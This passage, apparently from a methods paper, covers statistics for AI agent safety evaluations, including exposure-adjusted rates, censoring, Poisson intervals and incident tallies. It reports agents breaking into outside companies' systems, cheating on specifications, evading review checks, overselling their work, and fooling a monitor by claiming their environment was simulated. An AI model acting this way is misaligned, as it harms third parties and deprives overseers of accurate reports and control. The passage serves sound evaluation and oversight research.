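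That case shows one way longer runs can produce more cheating. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software generated many versions and favored those with the best visible scores, so it discarded the honest version once the table appeared. Each additional version was another chance for an exploit to appear, and one exploit was enough to beat the honest versions.

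In the experiment on search length, more steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. But a gap measured at step 40 describes the state of the program at that point, not the probability that the agent takes its first shortcut there, so we can't use it to determine whether the hazard of cheating rises.

### More reasoning effort, with opposite results

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting. Higher effort may increase exposure, by giving the agent more time to find and try forbidden routes, and it may change the hazard per step. Two sources from 2026 seem to conflict on whether higher effort leads to more misbehavior.

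The first is OpenAI's report on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had set up an unauthorized message board to share findings. Bouke estimates from a chart in the report that participation in the board was about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and rose steadily to about 7% at the highest. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more effort.

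The chart does not show whether the hazard itself rose. Suppose the highest setting gave agents 20 times as much reasoning as one of the low settings, and the chance of joining the board was constant per unit of reasoning. A participation rate of 7% at the highest setting would then correspond to about 0.4% at the low setting, which is hard to tell from zero on a chart. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to know how much reasoning each agent had done when it first joined. The agents also influenced one another through the board, so they were not independent.

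The second source, *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), is a controlled experiment that ran two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, at low and maximum effort in simulated office jobs. Each job required a 100% completion score, which honest work could not reach because one or two items were impossible to complete. In two of the three conditions, a prohibited tool would have made that score reachable, but no agent called it in 840 runs.

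No violations occurred in 420 runs at maximum effort, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.7%, if the runs were independent and equally risky. Xu and Wu's limits for separate conditions are higher, at 3.5% for Terra and 5.2% for Sol. Higher effort did make agents look up the scoring rules more often. But the increase was largest where the prohibited tool had no effect on the score, so Xu and Wu doubt that the agents were searching for a loophole.

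Bouke tries to reconcile the two results by suggesting that the software in the experiment blocked prohibited calls, so that no violation could occur however often agents tried. This doesn't fit the design, because the tool worked in two conditions, and Xu and Wu report that agents made no prohibited calls at all, whether accepted or rejected. The agents' tendency to try must have been low.

A better explanation is that the two settings differed in the hazard per step, and that extra exposure adds little risk when the hazard is close to zero. Xu and Wu's agents had an explicit prohibition and an approved way to dispose of impossible items. They worked alone for at most 20 or 32 rounds of tool use. OpenAI's agents faced some tasks that may have been impossible, and they could learn from one another. They also had reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the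 road ahead*. Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The range of effort also differed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some of the reasoning budgets were far larger than those in OpenAI's public products. Xu and Wu's maximum was the highest setting available to a single agent through the public interface, so it may correspond to a point on OpenAI's chart where participation was still low. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the incident and the experiment, although an unreleased research model led the break-in. Knowing which model was used is therefore not enough to predict how its behavior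 changes with effort.

SpecBench is compatible with both results because it measures a different kind of failure. Its agents mostly left work incomplete in ways the visible tests could not detect, and larger programs have more places where this can happen. An agent could often do this without ever calling a prohibited tool.

### Comparing a 50-step benchmark with a 500-step one

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per step of a first harmful action on half of its tasks and a 0.1% chance per step on the other half. Suppose also that nothing else ends its runs before they reach the step budget. Two evaluators test this agent on the same mix of tasks, one with a budget of 50 steps and the other with a budget of 500.

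| | 50-step benchmark | 500-step benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a harmful action | 34% | 70% |
| First harmful actions per 100 steps | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The agent looks twice as dangerous on the long benchmark as on the short one by one measure, and almost three times as dangerous on the short benchmark by the other, but neither difference is due to the agent.

The evaluators can fix this by comparing the same window of steps. If the second evaluator counts only the first 50 steps of each long run, both get 34% and 0.85. On real benchmarks, this works only if the tasks are similar and the longer ones are no riskier at the start, which is the assumption that failed in Zhao's experiments. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still on track at checkpoints chosen in advance, and running some tasks at two lengths. For misbehavior, an evaluator would record whether each run was still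 free of harmful actions at step 50, then compare the same tasks at both lengths.

The second evaluator should also show how the hazard changes over the run, with the number of runs still clean at each point. In the example, the rate is 0.85 per 100 steps over the first 50 steps and 0.20 over the remaining 450. The overall rate of 0.31 understates the early risk and overstates the late risk. The rate falls only because the riskier tasks drop out, which repeated runs of each task would reveal.

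Extrapolation is even riskier. If the first evaluator assumed a constant hazard of 0.85% and projected it to 500 steps, the predicted share of runs with a harmful action would be 99%, not 70%. A more flexible model, such as a Weibull curve or a discrete-time hazard regression, might do better, but METR's data show that curves can agree within the observed range and differ twentyfold outside it. An evaluator who wants to extrapolate should first test the model on run lengths not used to fit it. Bouke proposes such a test, which predicts results at held-out budgets, both when the budget is hidden from the agent and when it is disclosed.

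It is especially easy to read too much into a clean record on a short benchmark. With no harmful actions in 100 runs of 50 steps, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% per step. Even if the hazard is constant, up to 26% of 500-step runs could include a harmful action at that limit. If the hazard rises after step 50, the share could be higher, and more 50-step runs would not detect the increase.

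## Incident tallies and coding sessions with unknown exposure

Most of the comparisons so far had at least a count of the runs, but public tallies of AI incidents usually don't. Felony Bench, a semi-serious website by someone using the name Felpix, ranks AI companies by how often their agents have harmed or interfered with outsiders. After its entry for August 9, 2026, the scores were 8 for Anthropic, 8 for OpenAI, 1 for Meta, and 0 for Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

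These scores soon went out of date. In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, which had happened in January. The same month, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, so Google's score of zero had meant only that nobody had yet published a case. By October 16, OpenAI's own disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

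OpenAI's 19 can't simply replace the 8, because the two lists use different criteria. Felpix counts a case only if an agent affected a third party, so escaping from a test environment is not enough. OpenAI also lists misbehavior inside the company, such as an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. A looser definition gives a far larger number. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most not known to have caused real-world harm.

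### What a company's count depends on

The number of incidents on a public list is roughly a product of five factors:

published incidents = runs × share of runs in which an incident was possible × incidents per such run × share found × share published

Only the third factor describes how the agents behave when they have the opportunity. Suppose company R makes 5 million test runs and company S makes 100,000, and that a tenth of the runs at each company give the agent a route to outside systems. R's agents cause 2 incidents per 100,000 such runs, and R finds and publishes all of them. S's agents cause 20 per 100,000, and S finds and publishes half. On average, R will have 10 incidents on the list and S will have one, although S's agents are ten times as prone to cause them.

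The other factors affected the real lists. Of the 17 points on Felony Bench, 16 come from tests, and the other comes from an assistant that canceled other people's gym classes. A company that never tested its models' hacking skills could hardly have scored. Six of the points come from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Developers whose models the institute did not test could not have gained points that way.

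An incident count depends just as much on how hard the company searches. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because it searched old logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two affected organizations it reached had noticed nothing, so without the search the count would have been zero. Searches also take time. The four incidents OpenAI published in mid-October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. A list dated August 9 was therefore bound to be incomplete for June.

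Companies also differ in what they publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it issues with new models) and three were in an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference mostly reflects which company described individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Disclosure practices also change over time. OpenAI's six incident reports in September 2026 were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A rise in published incidents after such a change is weak evidence that agents got worse.

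Even the unit being counted varies. Five of OpenAI's eight points on Felony Bench come from the Hugging Face incident, one for each company affected. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute documented 19 actions by the two models it tested, from which Felpix derived the six points.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

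One of the companies, Anthropic, did publish a denominator. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during an exercise meant to involve only made-up targets. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

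The rate is 3/141,006, or about 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. For events this rare, the usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact Poisson interval. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number of incidents is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The lower limit of the 95% interval is 0.62, the value of μ at which three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 8.77, the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 141,006 gives an interval from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs. With only three incidents, the rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

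The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same organization. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. It also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, since four runs with the same flawed setup are not independent evidence.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

An agent in a sealed test environment can't break into an outside company, however reckless it is. Counting its run would increase the denominator of the incident rate with no chance of increasing the numerator. A company could then lower its rate by running more sealed tests, without changing its models.

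Anthropic had already screened the 141,006 runs to some extent, describing them as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but many may have had no working route to outside systems. If only a tenth had one, the denominator would be about 14,100, and the rate and its interval would both be ten times higher. The rate would be about 21 per 100,000 (interval about 4 to 62), or one incident in 4,700 runs instead of one in 47,000.

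The July search also missed some runs that had internet access. In September Anthropic reported that it had found these runs, which included the fourth incident, while assembling records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents). A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

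| Denominator | Incidents | Per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the runs reviewed in July (hypothetical) | 3 | 21 | 4–62 |
| All 141,006 runs reviewed in July | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4–6.2 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01–0.11 |
| 481 million transcripts | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0002–0.002 |

The highest rate in the table is about 25,000 times the lowest, although all four rows describe nearly the same events. The intervals don't reflect this spread, because a Poisson interval covers only chance variation in the count. The bottom row is useful for measuring how often Anthropic's whole program of training and testing led to a break-in. That measure includes runs in sealed environments because sealing is a safeguard. A measure of how a model behaves once it can reach a real company would exclude those runs.

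For that question, even the top row may be too diluted. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, a model involved in one of the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently in a simulation, and the scenario was designed to provoke the behavior. But the gap between 80% and 2.1 in 100,000 suggests that the real incidents were rare mainly because few runs combined an open connection with an exercise the model could not finish in the intended way.

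Runs also differ in length. The incident runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If most of the 141,006 runs ended within minutes, the rate per run would be a poor estimate of the risk in a day-long run. Anthropic doesn't give the total hours that runs spent with a connection, which a reader would need to calculate a rate per hour.

The Poisson interval assumes that incidents are independent, and these were not, because one outside partner built all the evaluations involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. If we treat the three July incidents as a single event, the interval for such events runs from 0.02 to 4.0 per 100,000 runs. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, compared with 14 times when the incidents are counted separately.

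### Estimating what the search missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same idea can be applied to two searches of the same logs. If the first search finds n₁ incidents, the second finds n₂, and b incidents turn up in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / b

For Anthropic's two searches this gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents remain to be found, provided that the searches missed incidents independently of each other. However, Anthropic used AI agents for the first search and Claude for the second, so both may well have missed the same incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before the second search.

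There is direct evidence of such shared blind spots. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company could therefore report far fewer incidents than a competitor because its monitors read the agents' explanations.

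A better check is to insert known cases, such as 50 transcripts of realistic break-ins, into the logs and see how many the search finds. If it found 40, the detection rate would be about 80%, and the evaluator could divide the number of real incidents found by 0.8 to estimate the total. This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Misbehavior in real coding sessions

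Incident lists seldom include uneventful runs. Collections of everyday sessions include sessions with and without incidents, so they can be used to calculate a rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents such as Claude Code. It cites a 2026 analysis by the research organization Transluce, which found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

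Monitor evasion here means an agent weakened a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a required review to merge its code. Overselling means it gave the user a falsely favorable account of what it had done. A language model judged each session, and the Transluce researchers called a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. They warned against comparing models on these figures because developers had used each model for a different, non-random set of tasks.

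A rate per session depends on how long sessions are. Baumann and colleagues' current collection, which is larger than the one Transluce analyzed, averages about 13 user prompts and 110 tool calls per session. At those averages, 1.9% of sessions corresponds to roughly one affected session per 670 prompts, or per 5,800 tool calls. Session length also differs widely between products. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median session had one user message with Codex, five with Claude Code and eight with OpenCode. If every agent had the same 0.2% chance of severe misbehavior per message, the chance of severe misbehavior in a session of median length would be 0.2% with Codex, 1.0% with Claude Code and 1.6% with OpenCode.

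Tang and colleagues found a difference between two kinds of coding agent that is much larger per user turn than per session. They identified 16,118 episodes of misalignment in 20,574 sessions, defining misalignment as a breakdown that led the developer to correct or push back against the agent. They compared agents built into code editors with agents run from a command line, where sessions are longer. The editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user turn and the command-line sessions had 0.051, a ratio of 2.6. From the paper's percentages, we calculate about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of only 1.25.

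The amount of work per user turn also varies. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks from the command line, so an agent may do much more between messages, and developers may watch it less closely. Because Tang and colleagues could count only what developers objected to, the lower command-line rate may partly reflect less supervision. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also differ in agents and tasks, and they do not compare models. One of their two datasets doesn't record the model, and in the other, nearly 95% of the responses they annotated came from Claude models.

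The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Baumann and colleagues found that code changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines when agents wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it. The overall rate was 0.13, so the agent-written changes must have made up only about 3% of the lines, and at most about 6% allowing for rounding. They would then account for about a tenth of the flaws, and at most a fifth, although 41% of sessions were of this kind. So although agent-written code had almost four times as many flaws per line as human-written code, these sessions seem to have introduced fewer flaws each than the average session, because their changes were so much smaller.

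### Sessions in which evasion was impossible

Many coding sessions have no required tests, approvals or other checks, and the Transluce researchers note that such sessions can't contain monitor evasion. They are equivalent to sealed test runs. If a quarter of the sessions had a check to evade, the evasion rate among those would be 7.6%, rather than the 1.9% across all sessions.

This can distort a comparison between models even if sessions are equally long. Suppose that developers mostly use model J on projects with strict review rules and model K on projects without them:

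| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a required review | 800 | 200 |
| – of which with evasion | 16 (2%) | 8 (4%) |
| Sessions without one | 200 | 800 |
| – of which with evasion | 0 | 0 |
| Evasion in all sessions | 1.6% | 0.8% |

When a review is required, K is twice as likely as J to evade it, although K looks half as likely to do so when all sessions are counted together. Comparing the models within each kind of session, as in the second row, is called stratification. An evaluator can get a single figure for each model by applying each model's rates to the same mix of sessions. If half the sessions had a required review, J would evade review in 1% of all its sessions and K in 2%.

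The real data are at least as uneven. Almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one developer, perhaps because that developer's projects had unusually detailed review rules. Without those sessions, the overall rate would probably be about 1%. Misbehavior also persists across sessions. Tang and colleagues found it in 52% of sessions that followed a misaligned session in the same project, compared with 34% of other sessions. Evaluators should therefore treat the project or developer, like a simulated town, as the independent unit when calculating an interval.

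### Regression with an exposure offset

Stratification becomes impractical when sessions differ in many ways at once, because most of the groups end up nearly empty. Regression can adjust for several differences together. If session i has exposure uᵢ, such as its number of tool calls, a Poisson regression for the number of harmful actions is

log(expected harmful actions) = log(uᵢ) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

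The x's describe features such as the model, the type of task and whether a review is required. The exposure offset, log(uᵢ), has a coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of harmful actions. Exponentiating a β gives a rate ratio, not an odds ratio.

Transluce's judge recorded only whether a session contained a behavior, not how often. For such yes-or-no data, the corresponding equation for the probability pᵢ is

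log[−log(1 − pᵢ)] = log(uᵢ) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

This rearranges the constant-rate formula from the drug trials, 1 − e^(−rate × time), with exposure in place of time.

The offset therefore again assumes a constant hazard. An evaluator can test this assumption by estimating the coefficient of log(uᵢ) instead of fixing it at 1. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that a session four times as long had only about twice as many harmful actions. But a coefficient below 1 could also arise because developers give longer sessions to the agents or tasks they trust most.

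Another difficulty is that misbehavior can make coding sessions longer. A developer who catches an agent in a false claim writes more messages to sort it out. Those messages enlarge the denominator, which lowers the agent's misbehavior rate per message. An evaluator can avoid this by using the first-event rate.

Neither method can correct for differences that nobody recorded. If developers give their hardest tasks to the newest model, and the logs don't record difficulty, the newest model will look worse than it is. The Transluce researchers would like to see the same tasks replayed with different agents, which would remove this bias.

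No adjustment can recover missing sessions, either. Baumann and colleagues point out that if a developer abandons everything an agent produced, the session never enters the public record. Those may be the sessions that went worst. If abandoned sessions made up a tenth of the true total and 10% of them contained severe monitor evasion, the overall rate would be 2.7% instead of the recorded 1.9%. In addition, 16% of the recorded sessions come from the project that develops the logging tool.

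### The case for raw counts

When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the harm to that company is no smaller because the agent's other 47,000 runs were harmless. The public bears the total harm, and a company that doubles its use of agents while cutting the incident rate by a third still causes a third more incidents. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire, or an insurer estimating next year's claims, therefore needs the total, which dividing by exposure would obscure.

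Counts also avoid one kind of manipulation that is possible with rates. A company can make almost any number of incidents look negligible by choosing a denominator as large as 481 million, but a count of four break-ins doesn't depend on a denominator. Felpix's rule of counting only cases that affected third parties suits this purpose fairly well, because it leaves out escapes that harmed nobody.

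But a total for this purpose should measure harm, and incident counts do that only crudely. On Felony Bench, canceling strangers' gym classes counts the same as breaking into Hugging Face. The total must also be reasonably complete. A raw count needs no denominator, but it depends on how hard each company searched and how much it published. If customers and regulators punish the company with the most reported incidents, companies will have a reason to search less. A regulator who wants to rely on totals would have to require every company to search its logs to the same standard and report what it finds.

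## An audit of what 102 agent evaluations record

Few published evaluations contain enough detail to calculate the measures described so far. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and 22 incident reports dated between January 2025 and late September 2026. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings, incident databases and the publications of developers and safety institutes, followed citations, and stopped after two rounds in a row turned up nothing new. An evaluation qualified if its agents acted over more than one step and it measured at least one of unauthorized action, safe stopping, cheating against a specification, exhausted budgets or persistence. An incident qualified only if it had a primary source, such as the developer's own report.

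For each evaluation, Bouke asked what counts as one attempt at the task, how many attempts an agent gets, and whether it knows the limit. Bouke also asked which endings the evaluators recorded, whether they separated blocked actions from successful ones, and whether they released step-by-step logs. A script then used the answers to determine which hazards a reader could estimate.

### What the evaluations left out

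| What the evaluators recorded or released | Clearly | In part |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful effect or a violated specification | 87 | – |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 | 11 |
| Both of the above | 20 | – |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| An exhausted budget, separately from failure | 10 | 10 |
| Step-by-step logs | 20 | 6 |

Bouke counted 79 evaluations that recorded running out of budget and failing as the same outcome, so readers can't tell which runs were censored or how many were still at risk at each step. In 90 evaluations, Bouke found no statement of whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluators also used 17 units of attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Hazards per tool call and per minute can't be compared without a conversion, which few evaluators supply.

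Only the 26 evaluations that released at least some step-by-step logs could support an estimate of any hazard. A reader could estimate the hazard of a harmful effect in eleven of them and of a safe stop in three, sometimes after relabeling the logs. Three evaluations recorded exhausted budgets separately from failures, and no evaluation met every condition.

Xu and Wu's experiment with office tasks came closest, but it lacked a separate outcome for safe stopping. Even with one, it would reveal little about how harm competes with other endings, because no agent used the prohibited tool. But its logs do show how much a finer measure of exposure can matter. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, a revised account of the experiment, report that only 30 of the 840 runs included a tool result indicating that the prohibited tool would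 count toward the agent's target when the agent could still use it. With no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.4% for all 840 runs, but about 10% for those 30.

The incident reports have similar gaps. Nine of the 22 leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five contain no information about stopping. Attempts to stop belong in the record. In one report, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times. An evaluator who recorded only how the run ended would conclude that the agent never stopped.

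In 20 of the 22 incidents (91%), the environment let the agent produce an effect outside its permitted scope. Developers seldom report attempts that a sandbox blocked, so successful attempts dominate any collection of incidents, and the 91% can't be read as the share of all attempts that environments let through.

### Attempts and successful effects

In symbols, the hazard of a harmful action in Bouke's framework is

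e = a × b

Here a is the chance of a prohibited attempt at a given step, and b is the chance that it succeeds. An evaluator can estimate both by logging blocked attempts, which occur with probability a × (1 − b), as well as successful ones. If 6% of steps contain a blocked attempt and 2% a successful one, a is 8% and b is 25%. If the same model tries just as often in a sandbox that lets through only 5% of attempts, the rate of successful attempts, e, falls from 2% to 0.4%. An evaluator who counted only successful attempts would wrongly conclude that the model had become five times safer.

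A less capable agent can benefit in the same way. Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, gave models an unanswerable quiz inside a sandbox and told them not to cheat. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

| | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 25 | 25 |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 23 | 4 |
| Runs in which cheating succeeded | 3 | 2 |
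| Share of attempting runs that succeeded | 13% | 50% |

o4-mini was almost six times as likely to attempt to cheat as the other model, but their counts of successful cheating differ by only one run. Both models ran in the same sandbox, so *b* can't depend on the environment alone. It also depends on the agent's skill and on which attempt it chooses. Bouke accepts this and adds that *a* depends on the environment too, because agents react to the tools available and to earlier blocks.

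Ivanov's figures depend on what counts as success. Some agents found the stored answers but admitted defeat instead of finishing the cheat. If the harm is reading a forbidden file, those attempts count as successes. The figures are also shares of runs, not hazards. A sandbox that blocks 95% of attempts will fail in about 40% of runs if the agent makes ten independent attempts in each.

An agent may not be capable enough to reach the point where it could misbehave. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) planted malicious instructions on web pages to test whether agents operating a computer would follow them. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the instructions, so the researchers added a version of the test that starts on that page. In that version, agents pursued the malicious goal in up to 92.5% of cases, but no agent achieved it in more than 66.2%. In a more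 realistic test that began at the start of the task, Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, carried out the malicious goal in 83% of cases. If an attack success rate is low because the agent is incompetent, it may rise with the next model.

An evaluator can remove the environment's influence by making sure that every attempt works. Bouke cites such a comparison from *The Missing Boundary* (2026). Agents lost control, meaning they took unauthorized actions with outside effects, in 62% of runs when they had degraded information about the limits on their authority, and in none when the researchers restored that information but left the prohibited action available. Since b was 1 in both conditions, the whole difference came from how often agents tried. In a separate test, the rate was 87% when a summary of the agents' earlier work omitted the limits and zero when it included them.

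*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) is another study that Bouke uses to separate a from b, but it is less informative than it looks because it measured attempted and completed violations in different runs. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 a simulated banking tool and a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They report that, on prompts that required arithmetic, the model attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. The attempt rate comes from runs in which the software blocked every violation, and the completion rate comes from runs in which it let every violation through. Bouke treats the two rates as measurements of the same runs.

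The researchers ran 50 of each kind, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which can't be a count of runs. Most likely, 41 runs of each kind contained a violation, which is 82% of 50, and the researchers divided the 41 runs where the violation succeeded by all 100 runs. If so, the model broke the rule equally often in both settings, and the apparent b of one half would mean only that the researchers switched blocking on for half the runs.

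Real restrictions also change how agents behave. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. On the tasks that remained solvable, the strictest policy raised the share of runs that timed out from 12.0% to 16.4%, and successful runs needed 14% more tool calls than comparable unrestricted runs. A stricter sandbox can therefore lower b while giving agents more steps in which to try something else.

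The agents hit at least one block in 675 of 2,051 trials, but this is not a misbehavior rate. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so many of the blocked actions were ordinary attempts to do the job. The number of blocks also depends heavily on retries. Trials that hit the network restriction had an average of 10.5 network denials, while trials that hit a privilege restriction had an average of 1.4 privilege denials. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether to count retries of the same download as separate attempts.

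### A record for every step

Bouke proposes that evaluators log one row per step. This table lists the fields and fills them in for the last step of an invented run:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, scenario, model and agent, and any task or group it shares with other runs | Run 1, task 12, model M |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within the rules, only by breaking them, or not at all | Only by breaking them |
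| Budget and disclosure | The number of steps allowed, and whether the agent knows it | 5, not disclosed |
| Step | The position in the run, in a stated unit | 3 |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, harmful effect, shutdown by a monitor, ordinary step or another ending | Harmful effect |
| Success of the attempt | Whether a prohibited attempt took effect, or the value of b if the environment fixes it | Yes |
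| Attempt to stop | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it | No |
| Monitor | None, watching, or ended the run at this step | Watching |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop after the harmful effect | Detected, not repaired |
| Terminal or censored | Whether the run ended here or reached its budget | Terminal |
| Source | The location of the raw log | Log file 1 |

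Most of the calculations need only a few of these fields. Here is a complete invented log of eight runs with a budget of five steps, with each run on one line to save space:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | blocked | **harm** | | |
| 2 | work | completed | | | |
| 3 | blocked | work | blocked | work | work, budget reached |
| 4 | work | safe stop | | | |
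| 5 | work | work | work | completed | |
| 6 | work | work | blocked | **harm** | |
| 7 | work | work, then test machine crashed | | | |
| 8 | work | safe stop | | | |

The runs contain 24 steps in total, which is the exposure. With two harmful actions, the exposure-adjusted rate is 2/24, or 8.3 per 100 steps. The agents made six prohibited attempts, four of which were blocked. So a, the number of attempts per step, averages 6/24 = 25%, and b, the share of attempts that were not blocked, averages 2/6 = 33%. Their product is again 8.3%.

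To get the hazards and the cumulative incidence, the evaluator counts the runs still going at each step:

| Step | Runs still going | Harmful actions | Other endings | Hazard of harm | Chance of reaching the step | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 46.9% | 15.6% |
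| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 0 |

Run 7 drops out of the second column after step 2 but doesn't count as an ending, because the crash had nothing to do with the agent. The cumulative incidence of harm by step 5 is 31%. The plain share of harmful runs is lower, at 2/8 = 25%, because calculating it this way treats run 7 as if it would have stayed harmless. One minus Kaplan–Meier gives 1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 50%, the estimated risk if agents could neither finish nor stop. Eight runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for larger samples. A reader couldn't have calculated any of these figures if the evaluator had reported only two completed runs and six failures.

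The proposed record has gaps. It marks a run as censored only when it reaches the budget, so an evaluator should add a reason for any other cutoff, such as the crash in run 7. It measures exposure in a single unit, and adding the tokens and time used at each step would let readers convert to others. It also treats the first harmful effect as the end of the run. For a simulated town, where one agent may commit a hundred crimes, the evaluator would have to keep adding rows after the first crime.

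### Why it matters whether the agent knows its budget

Telling an agent its budget doesn't bias the results at that budget, because the censoring of a run stopped at step 20 is harmless whether or not the agent knew the limit. But an agent that knows the limit may behave differently as it gets close to it, and then the results don't apply to other budgets.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a first harmful action at each step, rising to 10% in the last three steps before a known limit because it cuts corners there. Suppose also that nothing else ends its runs.

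| | Budget of 20 steps | Budget of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within the first 20 steps | 39% | 18% |
| Harm within the whole run | 39% | 55% |

An evaluator who tested only the 20-step budget and projected its average hazard to 50 steps would predict harm in 70% of runs, not 55%. Comparing the same steps under both budgets doesn't work here, because steps 18 to 20 are the end of one run and the middle of the other. If the budget were hidden from the agent, the first 20 steps would be comparable.

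Hiding the budget still wouldn't justify extrapolating to steps nobody has observed. According to *Breaking Bad* (2026), which examined the internal activity of several open models, an agent becomes more likely to cheat the longer it works on a difficult task where failures accumulate. A short test could end before enough failures had built up to make cheating more likely.

There is little direct evidence on how much disclosure matters in practice. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure with agents that repaired small programs under a token limit. Enforcing the limit lowered the share of programs repaired by 20 percentage points. Announcing the enforced limit changed that share by −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7) compared with adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The irrelevant sentence alone raised the share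 by 7.2 points, so a comparison with no added sentence would have made disclosure appear to raise it by 4.4 points.

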